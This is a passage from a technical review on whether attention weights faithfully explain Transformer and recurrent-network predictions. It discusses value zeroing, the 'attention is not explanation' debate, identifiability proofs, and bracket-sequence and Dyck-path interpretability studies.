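Defenders of attention can reply that raw weights are the wrong quantity to compare, because they leave out the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, which gives $\alpha_{ij}\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$.

Suppose a decoder puts 0.8 of its attention weight on a pause and 0.2 on a vowel. If the pause's value vector has length 0.1 and the vowel's has length 3, the weighted lengths are 0.08 and 0.6. The vowel contributes more than seven times as much as the pause, even though it has a quarter of the weight.

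Besides BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on the cross-attention of German–English translation models, by matching each English word to the German word with the highest value. They did this for the word the decoder was about to produce and for the word it had just received as input. The table gives the error rates of the best layer:

| Row used for a word | Raw weights | Weighted by vector length |
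|---|---|---|
| When the decoder produces it | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| When the decoder receives it | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Weighting by vector length reduced the error by about five or six points, mainly because the end-of-sentence symbol received large weights but had short vectors. With the better row, this brought the error below fast-align's 28.4%. Choosing the right row made a bigger difference, of 16 to 18 points, and also mattered in Chen and colleagues' study.

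Early decoder layers attended to the source of the word they had just received, and later layers to the source of the next word. This may explain why attention in the first two decoder layers of the speech study's base model had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.18 with saliency. Papi and colleagues used the attention row for the token about to be produced. If the early layers are still attending to the source of the previous token, shifting their rows by one should raise the correlation, which would be easy to check.

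### Value zeroing

The length of a vector doesn't show what effect it has when the model adds it to everything else. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) therefore measure how much position i draws on position j in a layer by setting j's value vector to zero in every head. They run the rest of the layer as usual and compare the new state of i with the original. The score is the cosine distance between the two states, which is 0 if they point the same way and grows with the angle between them.

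They leave the queries and keys unchanged. Removing position j altogether would change its key, and the softmax would then give the other positions different weights. The result would combine the effect of losing j's content with the effect of changing the attention pattern.

Suppose position i has the old state (3,0) and puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two frames, whose value vectors are (2,0) and (0,2). The weighted vectors, (1,0) and (0,1), both have length 1, so Kobayashi and colleagues' method rates the frames as equal. Without normalisation and the feed-forward network, the new state is (3,0) + (1,0) + (0,1) = (4,1). Zeroing the first frame gives (3,1), at a cosine distance of 0.003 from (4,1). Zeroing the second gives (4,0), at a distance of 0.030. The second frame has ten times the effect by this measure because the first frame's vector points in the same direction as the old state.

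Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues tested several such scores on BERT, using sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "Kristen has fixed this chair", for example, the verb must be "has" rather than "have" because the subject is "Kristen". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token, measured the drop in the probability of the correct form, and computed the rank correlation between these drops and each score. To get one score for the whole network, they multiplied the maps of successive layers.

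| Score | Original BERT | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention weighted by vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with the residual path and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Raw attention did worse than random numbers. Value zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. That is lower than most correlations in the speech study, although the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Multiplying maps is a crude way to follow information through twelve layers, which may partly explain the weak result.

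Adding the residual path made the scores worse, even though it is part of the computation. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* offers an explanation. The residual path carries a state into which earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions, so counting all of it as the position's own content understates the influence of other positions. The same explanation applies to Kobayashi and colleagues' low 2021 estimate of context mixing in BERT.

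In speech, value zeroing agreed with the silencing and blanking experiments that Mohebbi and colleagues ran on the French homophones. In an encoder-only recogniser, it showed that the article contributed most to the noun in layers 10, 12 and 15. Classifiers trained to tell singular from plural also improved sharply around layer 10. In Whisper, value zeroing showed a contribution from the written article among the decoder's earlier tokens.

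In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) compared three kinds of map from translation models. They found that attention and value-zeroing maps resembled each other more than either resembled a gradient-based saliency map. Attention would therefore look like a better explanation of the output when compared with value zeroing than when compared with gradients.

The researchers also fed the maps into newly trained translation models as extra information. For French to English, the BLEU score rose from 28.8 to 40.0 with attention and value zeroing, but only to 30.0 with gradients. The maps may have leaked part of the answer, because the researchers computed them from the reference translations and supplied them during testing too. The higher scores therefore don't establish that attention and value zeroing are more faithful than gradients. A table that only marked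 which French and English words were the same part of speech raised the score to 43.5.

Papi and colleagues' models would allow a better test of the reply about value vectors. One could weight the cross-attention by vector length, or apply value zeroing to it, and correlate the result with the saliency of the encoder states, a comparison that context mixing in the encoder does not affect. If the base model's correlation rose well above 0.752, the raw weights would explain part of the shortfall. If it stayed the same, the cause would be something else, such as the later parts of the decoder or the saliency map itself. Running the masking twice with different random patches would help to distinguish these causes, because cross-attention can't be expected to match the saliency map much better than the saliency maps from the two runs match each other.

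## Text classifiers and the dispute over attention as explanation

Papi and colleagues asked whether attention in speech models shows what the output depends on. Researchers had spent years disputing the same question for text classifiers, which sort documents into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Two studies in 2019 found that the words with the most attention were often not the ones the prediction depended on, and that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. A third study objected that these tests allowed too much freedom in choosing the alternative weights. Researchers never reached a general answer, because the results varied from one dataset to the next.

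Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which are older and simpler than Transformers. The network processes the text in both directions and produces one state per word. A single attention step then gives each word one weight, adds up the weighted states, and passes the sum to a small final layer that predicts the category. Each document has one row of weights instead of a square map, so these results are not direct evidence about boxes. The reasoning still applies to each row of a Transformer's map, because its weights are also used to compute a weighted sum.

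### Attention compared with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on tasks that included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and identifying patients with diabetes from hospital notes.

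To test the first idea, they measured a word's importance in two ways, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that word and by how much the prediction changed when they removed it. They compared each resulting ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table has two figures, there is one for each category.

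| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, word-by-word network | Word removal, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the posts about sport, the figure is only 54 to 57%.

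The word-by-word network computes each state from a single word, and its attention agreed much better with the gradients than the recurrent network's did. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the recurrent network mixes context into each state.

The many irrelevant words in long documents could also lower τ, because their order in each ranking is more or less random. This noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the gradient and removal rankings contain the same irrelevant words, and in nearly every task they agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

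### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace left the states unchanged and replaced only the weights. One classifier gave the word "waste" a large weight in a film review and classified the review as negative with near certainty. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the classifier's output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For the same review, the search found weights that favoured the word "was" instead. They measured the difference between the old weights α and the new weights β by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

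$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Papi and colleagues used. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. Moving half of the weight to words that had none gives half the maximum, about 0.35. For many documents, the search came close to the maximum.

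The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few telltale words in the notes determine these cases, so the classifier has to attend to them. When it predicted that the patient was not diabetic, very different weights gave much the same prediction.

### Removing the heaviest weights

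In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Because they did this at the attention step, context mixing in the earlier layers could not affect the comparison. They tested only whether attention ranks the states correctly, an easier standard to meet than ranking the original words correctly.

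One of their networks attends to sentences and sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. They removed the sentence with the largest attention weight and, separately, a sentence chosen at random. In 8.7% of cases only the first removal changed the decision, and in 1.3% only the second did, so attention was clearly better than chance at finding sentences that affect the decision. But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision, even though a question has only about six sentences on average. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic, so this result need not be a fault of attention.

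They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed, ranking them either by attention or by gradient, which measures how the decision responds to a small increase in an item's weight. In all 16 of their networks that mixed context before the attention step, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer for more than half of the documents.

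Part of this advantage comes from what the test counts as importance. The final layer is linear, so the gradient is large for items that favour the chosen category over the others. An item can also have a large weight because it is strong evidence against the decision. Take an invented review with three sentences, where a positive total means a positive review:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total |
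|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Evidence for "positive" | −1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight × evidence | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Removing sentence 1 and rescaling raises the total from 0.6 to 2.2, a large change that leaves the decision the same. Removing sentence 2 lowers it to −0.43 and reverses the decision. The gradient ranking puts sentence 2 first, so one removal is enough. The attention ranking starts with sentence 1, and removing sentence 2 as well still leaves the total positive. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance as influence on any category, and attention might do better by that standard.

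Decisions changed much sooner in networks whose encoder states covered only a word and its close neighbours, and sooner still in networks that did not mix context at all. In the networks without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many states, so that no single state matters much.

How well attention explains a prediction also depends partly on the states it combines. The states of a recurrent network can become nearly alike, and then almost any weights give nearly the same sum, as with the equal value vectors in the six-frame example. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that training recurrent networks to keep their states more diverse made predictions more sensitive to shuffled weights, and that fewer highly weighted states then had to be removed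 to change a decision.

### Training a rival model

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but objected to their search for alternative weights. A classifier computes its weights with learned parameters that have to work for every document. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each document. An average film review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights produce the same number. No trained model had produced the alternative weights, and Jain and Wallace had noted that the attention step might be unlikely to produce them.

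Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. For each document, the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{new}},\hat y_{\text{old}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,\alpha_{\text{old}})$$

where TVD is the difference between the two predictions and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. They also tested a recurrent network with equal weights for all words. In a further test, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If a set of weights picks out informative words, it should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the diabetes task, a task of telling two kinds of anaemia apart, and two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDb.

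| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | learned as usual | 77.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| Recurrent | equal | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Recurrent | trained to differ | 77.5 | 94.2 | 82.3 | 90.6 |
| Word-by-word | equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Word-by-word | learned by itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Word-by-word | from the usual recurrent network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
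| Word-by-word | from a network trained to differ | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

Classifiers with equal attention weights did almost as well as those with learned weights on SST, the hockey and baseball posts, and a set of news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the posts and the news articles from their other tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest agreement between attention and gradients on the hockey and baseball posts, where attention was hardly needed.

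The networks trained to produce different attention weights predicted as well as the originals. Their average divergence from the original weights was 0.41 to 0.51, equivalent to moving about 60 to 75% of the weight to new words. For a given change in the weights, however, their predictions differed more from the originals' than in Jain and Wallace's search. Some of this divergence can also arise without special training. On the diabetes task, retraining the ordinary network from different random starting values produced quite different weights for patients without diabetes.

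The rival weights mostly did badly in the word-by-word network. On IMDb they scored 70.0, far below the 86.3 for equal weights. The rival weights in this test came from networks pushed even further from the original, but the IMDb network still predicted as well as the ordinary one, with an F1 of 90.5. It probably attended to uninformative words whose states had received content from informative ones.

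Wiegreffe and Pinter take the failure of the rival weights as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. That is reasonable, but the test measures whether a word is informative on its own, which makes a heatmap plausible. It doesn't establish that the recurrent network relied on that word, because the network can also get the word's content from other states. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their rival models should make researchers cautious about treating it as faithful. According to Kadem and Zheng, this exchange helped move the field from looking at attention patterns to switching off attention heads.

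### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were using attention to explain predictions. Most participants in the dispute wanted to know which input words a prediction depended on, which is what saliency methods are designed to show. These methods take into account the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step of it, after the hidden states have already mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

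They think convenience is a weak defence of attention, because computing a gradient takes only one extra pass through the network. But masking methods like the one Papi and colleagues used are far slower.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency also has problems. When blanking out a word harms the output, the cause may be how unusual the altered input is, as with switching off a head. Scores for single words also leave out how the words interact. And they consider it perfectly legitimate to study what attention does inside a network. Much of the work on speech segments is of this kind. A saliency map can show which frames a word depends on, but whether the encoder groups those frames into a unit is a question about its internal organisation.

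They also point out that the evidence was narrow. In research they cite, random attention weights hardly affected text classifiers, while equal weights made a translation system much worse. A speech recogniser's decoder resembles the translation system because it has to find a different part of the input for each output token. The classifier results may therefore understate how important attention is in speech recognition.

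### Why the weights are not unique

Transformers can also produce the same output from different weights, and Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved when this must be possible. In one row of a map, a head computes the sum Σ_j α_j v_j over n positions, where each value vector v_j has d entries. Suppose we add a change β_j to every weight. The output stays exactly the same, and the new weights are still valid, if

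$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j v_j=0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j=0,\qquad \alpha_j+\beta_j\ge 0\ \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition consists of d equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second adds one more. If the number of unknowns, n, is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution exists. The softmax makes every weight positive, so shrinking that solution enough always satisfies the third condition.

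The smallest example has d = 1 and three frames with the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 also give 2. On a heatmap, the first set of weights would seem to highlight the middle frame and the second set the two outer ones.

Many Transformers use d = 64, so other weights exist whenever a recording has more than 65 frames. Sixty-five frames last 5.2 seconds at 80 milliseconds each, or 1.3 seconds at 20 milliseconds each. An average sentence in the brain implant study has about 70 frames, so if that decoder's heads also had d = 64, each row could vary in at least five independent directions. A row over Whisper's 1,500 frames could vary in at least 1,435 directions.

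The proof guarantees that other weights exist, but they may look almost the same on a heatmap. Rows that put nearly all their weight on one frame are the hardest to change, because weight can only move away from that frame, and the other value vectors must then combine to replace its own. The sharp diagonals in speech recognisers are therefore harder to replace than broad boxes. To measure how much a particular box can change, one could use a standard linear program to find the smallest total weight inside the box among all valid weights that give the same output. If this minimum is close to the original total, that output requires the box.

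Brunner and colleagues also propose effective attention, which removes the part of each row of attention weights that cancels out when the head adds up its value vectors. In BERT, on texts of up to 128 tokens, effective attention resembled raw attention less as the text got longer. It also lacked the large weights that the middle layers give to the tokens separating two passages, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that those tokens contribute little. Effective weights can be negative, so they are not shares of a total.

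In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied that a head may be unable to produce these other weights. If the queries and keys have 64 entries, every row of the score table is a combination of at most 64 basic rows, however long the recording is. Brunner and colleagues change each row separately in their proof, and the resulting map usually breaks this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, though not always unique.

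Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection restricts the alternatives further, since one set of parameters has to serve every input. A rough count for the original Transformer illustrates this. A state has 512 entries, and the matrix $W_QW_K^{\top}$ that scores a pair of states has 64 × (512 + 512 − 64) = 61,440 free numbers. A recording of 70 frames fixes 70 × 64 = 4,480 numbers in a head's output. After 14 recordings, the outputs to match outnumber the free numbers, so another setting of that head would not normally reproduce them all exactly. It could still come close, and other parts of the network could change along with it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models had that freedom because they only had to match the final predictions. The next section describes a proof about bracket sequences that also considers whole models.

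Bhardwaj and colleagues' main remedy is to make the value vectors as long as the states. If each vector has 512 entries, the weights could be unique for up to 513 frames, or 41 seconds at 80 milliseconds per frame. They report that such changes did not reduce accuracy on text classification. Unique weights can still be unfaithful, because later layers might not use the head's output.

### Fake speech and hospital measurements

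Two studies from 2026 tested whether attention weights predict the effect of an intervention. Neither model's attention runs over time, so the results concern whether attention indicates what a model uses and don't address segmentation.

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) examines a detector of fake speech. The detector summarises each recording with six groups of acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in the voice and the frequency response of the microphone. These groups act as queries, and 13 layers of WavLM, each averaged over the whole recording, act as keys and values. The attention map therefore has one row for each group and one column for each layer. The detector bases its decision on the output of this attention step and on a plain average of the 13 layers.

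Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and measured the rise in the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. If attention is faithful, removing a heavily weighted layer should raise the error rate more. For recordings of a real voice played back through a loudspeaker, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and the rise in error was +0.62 (p = 0.03). For speech generated or altered by a computer, it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relation in either direction.

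With only 13 layers, both figures are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals are 0.1 to 0.9 for the replayed speech and −0.7 to 0.3 for the synthetic speech, so the two settings may differ less than the figures do. Neighbouring layers also carry similar information and can substitute for one another, which could hide a real relation in the synthetic speech.

Another of Won's interventions makes the difference more believable. Removing the output of the attention step raised the error on replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Since the detector did better on synthetic speech without this output, its attention weights could hardly explain why it was right there.

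This was not visible in the maps. When Won resampled the recordings 200 times, the average maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.993 with one another, and the most heavily weighted cell never changed. An average over thousands of recordings changes little under resampling, whether or not the model uses what the map shows. Likewise, the fact that the boxes recur in the brain implant study is not evidence that the decoders need them.

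The other model predicts the next values of hospital measurements, such as heart rate and blood acidity, that staff take at irregular times. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) designed it to attend to the latest value and recent trend of each variable. They repeated Serrano and Smith's procedure on a dataset with 37 variables. Removing the three most attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to almost 20 times its normal value of about 0.0023. The error rose for all 20 predicted variables they list, with increases from about a fifth for one marker of heart damage to more than a hundredfold for blood oxygen. Removing the three least attended variables barely changed the error.

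Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The model clearly depends on the variables it attends to most, but comparing them with the least attended ones is too easy a test. If three variables have almost no weight, setting those weights to zero hardly changes the sum. Removing the top three takes away their information and also enlarges the remaining weights, which are rescaled. In one of their examples, a prediction of creatinine (a marker of kidney function), the top three variables have 91% of the weight. Rescaling then makes the remaining weights 11 times as large, which may never have happened in training.

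The model adds the output of its attention to the last measured value, so this can be checked by comparing the model with a prediction that repeats the last value and uses no attention. If masking the top three variables makes the model worse than that prediction, some of the damage must come from the disruption itself, as it probably did when Gopinath and Rodriguez switched off only the diagonal heads. Removing three variables at random, and three chosen by gradients, would show how good the attention ranking is compared with others. Serrano and Smith made both comparisons. Without them, their networks would also have seemed to pass, since following the attention ranking often changed decisions sooner than a random order did.

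Faithfulness therefore has to be tested for each model and task, and sometimes for each kind of input. Won's two correlations come from the same trained network, and Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier needed its particular attention weights only for patients it classified as diabetic. A speech encoder could likewise depend on its boxes in fluent sentences but not in isolated words, where silence already marks the edges.

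## Bracket sequences: a proof about attention maps and a successful reading of them

Balanced brackets are a good test of whether a structure that a network handles must be visible in its attention maps, because we know their nested structure exactly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that it need not be, since a Transformer can predict brackets perfectly while attending equally to everything before each one. But in a closely related task, three mathematicians arrived at an algorithm that they could prove correct by studying a small Transformer's attention maps.

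### Brackets and stacks

A string is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, "([])" is balanced but "([)]" is not. Computer scientists call the set of balanced strings a Dyck language. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so the depths after each character in "([])" are 1, 2, 1 and 0. A bounded Dyck language has a maximum depth.

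The Transformers in these studies read a string from left to right and predict the next bracket. Several opening brackets may be allowed, but at most one closing bracket is. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The next closing bracket must match the one on top. One might therefore expect each closing bracket to attend to the bracket left on top after its partner is removed. In "([]", the row for "]" would put its weight on "(".

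Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020, *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*) found this pattern in two-layer networks with four heads, trained on strings of up to 50 brackets. They called a network compatible with a stack if, for every closing bracket that left something open, at least one head put its largest weight on the correct bracket. Networks that received a start symbol before each string were fully compatible at the training lengths. Without the symbol, the network for two bracket types was almost never compatible, yet it was also nearly perfect at those lengths. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets, it got 14.5% right, compared with 93.3% with the start symbol. The stack pattern was associated with better generalisation to longer strings, but a network could learn the training task without it.

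Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) then showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* how to build a stack-like solution by hand. One layer counts the depth at each bracket, and a second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The construction proves that such a solution exists but leaves open whether there are others.

### Solving the task with equal attention

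Wen and colleagues considered two-layer Transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. This ought to make the second layer's map easier to interpret, because the layer has nothing else to work with. Their main theorem gives a condition for predicting optimally at every length. Take any matched pair, with opening bracket o and closing bracket c, and any two later closing brackets q and q′ that leave something open. If s(q,o) is the attention score that q gives to o, the condition is

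$$s(q,o)-s(q,c)=s(q',o)-s(q',c)$$

The softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of weights, so if q gives o twice the weight it gives c, q′ must too. The value vector of c can then be twice as long as the value vector of o and point the opposite way, so that the pair adds nothing to the output. The network needs this cancellation because a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next.

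The condition is necessary if every bracket has a value vector that still has an effect after the network's rescaling step. It is sufficient if the first layer's vectors for the brackets are linearly independent and the feed-forward network is large enough.

Matched pairs have to cancel for the network to keep predicting the right closing bracket as strings get longer. Suppose the attention output is (1,0) if the open bracket is round and (0,1) if it is square, and each additional matched pair adds (0.1, 0.1) instead of canceling. After 1,000 pairs, the totals are (101,100) and (100,101). The network rescales both to the same length, leaving them less than one degree apart. With enough pairs, its predictions for the two cases become practically the same, although one string needs ")" and the other "]".

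The condition leaves the attention map almost entirely free. Equal attention to all positions satisfies it, because all the scores are then zero. Let A₁ be a vector for a round bracket at depth 1, B₂ a perpendicular vector for a square bracket at depth 2, and so on. An opening bracket contributes its vector and its partner contributes the negative of it:

| String so far | Sum of the value vectors | Depth | Bracket that can close |
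|---|---|---|---|
| ([] | A₁ + B₂ − B₂ = A₁ | 1 | ) |
| ([][] | A₁ + B₂ − B₂ + B₂ − B₂ = A₁ | 1 | ) |
| ([() | A₁ + B₂ + A₃ − A₃ = A₁ + B₂ | 2 | ] |

Equal attention divides each sum by the number of positions, and the rescaling undoes the division. In the last row, two brackets are still open. The residual path supplies the current depth, 2, so the feed-forward network can pick out B₂ and predict "]".

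The first layer can also compute depth with equal attention. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, their average is the depth divided by the number of positions. Averaging also divides the start symbol, stored in a separate entry, by the number of positions, so the ratio of the two entries is the depth. The attention maps of such a network look the same for every string of a given length. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be equal, and these were more than 99% accurate.

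This result goes further than the non-uniqueness within one head discussed in the previous section, where the alternative weights only had to reproduce a single output. Here one set of parameters works for every string, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no real model would produce.

The theorem assumes a network that rescales before adding the old state. The usual GPT design rescales afterwards, and equal attention then fails on very long strings because a contribution of A₁/1000 is negligible next to the old state, though matched pairs still have to cancel approximately. Wen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for networks that are only nearly optimal. For two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, the shortest strings it covers have 33 brackets, and if opening and closing are equally likely, the average excess error must be below about 2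 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary training doesn't come close to that, so experiments are needed to find out what trained networks do.

### What training finds

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, using two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Most of the second-layer maps were not stack-like, and networks that started from different random weights ended up with different maps.

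To measure this variation, the researchers added up the squared differences between corresponding cells of two maps. For one string of 16 brackets, the average over 40 networks was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random maps. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because random maps spread their weight thinly and so can't differ much. Two maps that put all of each row's weight on a single column, with a different column in each map, would score about 30.

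A test on 40 strings of 19 brackets is more convincing. Second-layer maps differed by 5 to 9 and third-layer maps by about 24 to 26, compared with 3.3 for random maps. First-layer maps hardly differed, and in the three-layer networks they were close to uniform, which would suit counting depth. The variation also depends on the design. When the researchers supplied type and depth directly instead of letting the first layer learn them, the score for the 16-bracket string fell to 0.24.

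The balance condition was useful in practice. The trained networks were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those whose matched pairs cancelled less well tended to be the least accurate. Wen and colleagues then penalised any change in a network's predictions when they put extra matched pairs in front of a string, which improved both the cancellation and the accuracy on long strings. For incomplete strings, cancellation no longer correlated with accuracy, but the penalty still helped. A heatmap of the weights can't show how well the pairs cancel, because that also depends on the value vectors.

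### Looking at one part at a time

Wen and colleagues call a method "myopic" if it examines one head or one weight matrix without the rest of the network. In the bracket example, someone who saw only the uniform attention map would wrongly conclude that the network ignores nesting, when the value vectors and the feed-forward network keep track of it.

They proved a similar result for weight matrices. Given two Transformers that do different things and a much larger network with random weights, one can almost always turn the large network into a close copy of either Transformer by setting some of its weights to zero. The two copies can be identical in any one matrix an observer chooses to examine. The large network has four times as many layers as the originals, so that matrix may belong to a layer that only passes its input on.

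A clear attention pattern isn't enough to show what a head does either. Wen and colleagues trained four-layer networks to copy a bracket string, a task that needs no attention because the residual path already carries each bracket to its own output. Some heads nevertheless attended only to closing brackets, or only to one type of bracket. The networks weren't parsing anything, though these patterns could easily be mistaken for part of a parser. Some networks also had a head that attended to the current position, which at least suits copying.

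A network can therefore handle nesting without having an attention map that shows it. This is also true of larger networks, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged and so only add to the possible solutions. But the proof does not establish how often training produces readable maps, especially in large models trained on speech, where the input follows no exact grammar and training may favour particular solutions. Wen and colleagues note that researchers often find heads with clear patterns in large models trained on text.

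### A network that needs its stack pattern

Some bracket networks do learn the stack pattern and depend on it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer networks with one head, but used 20 bracket types and depths of up to ten. In the second layer, at least 98% of the attention weight from closing brackets went to the bracket at the top of the stack. In harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one.

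As with the hospital model in the previous section, that comparison is an easy one, and rescaling the remaining weights could itself do damage. A further experiment by Sharma and colleagues avoids these problems. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong partner, then copied the state at the closing bracket from the original run into the altered one. Copying it before the second layer's attention never repaired the prediction, while copying it afterwards always did. The later copy was bound to work, because no subsequent step brings in anything from other positions. The earlier failure is informative because it means the type of the distant bracket had not yet reached the closing bracket's position.

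The number of bracket types may explain why these networks settled on a stack. The solution with equal attention uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues' main task needs only 8 directions, which fit easily into states with 50 entries, whereas Sharma and colleagues' task needs 200 and their states had at most 64 entries. Training the same network on increasing numbers of bracket types would test this explanation. Even in Sharma and colleagues' setting, the solution was not unique. One network, started from different random weights, did about equally well with the specialised attention in its first layer.

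### The zeta map on a small path

The mathematicians' task also uses balanced brackets, but only one type. Each opening bracket becomes a 1, drawn as a step up, and each closing bracket becomes a 0, drawn as a step down. The result is a Dyck path, which starts and ends at ground level and never goes below it. The zeta map rearranges the steps of one Dyck path to form another, and no two paths give the same result. Mathematicians use it to connect two formulas for a family of polynomials, the q,t-Catalan numbers.

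Take the path 110100:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6
step       1  1  0  1  0  0
level      1  2  1  2  1  0
```

An older algorithm for the map lists the level just before each step up, here 0, 1, 1. It then goes through this list from right to left several times, for k = 2, 1 and 0, writing a 1 for every entry equal to k − 1 and a 0 for every entry equal to k. The three rounds give 11, then 001, then 0, so the result is 110010. (Some authors read the result backwards with 0 and 1 swapped.)

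Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a Transformer to produce the zeta map's output from a Dyck path, using the 742,900 paths with 26 steps. The network had one encoder layer and one decoder layer with a single head, and was correct on all or nearly all paths. It had only one cross-attention map per path, so nobody had to choose among heads.

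When the decoder produced its first symbol, it attended to positions at the highest levels. The columns for steps up stayed empty throughout. As the output grew, the attention often moved down a slope from one 0 to the next, forming a triangle on the map. These patterns recurred across many paths.

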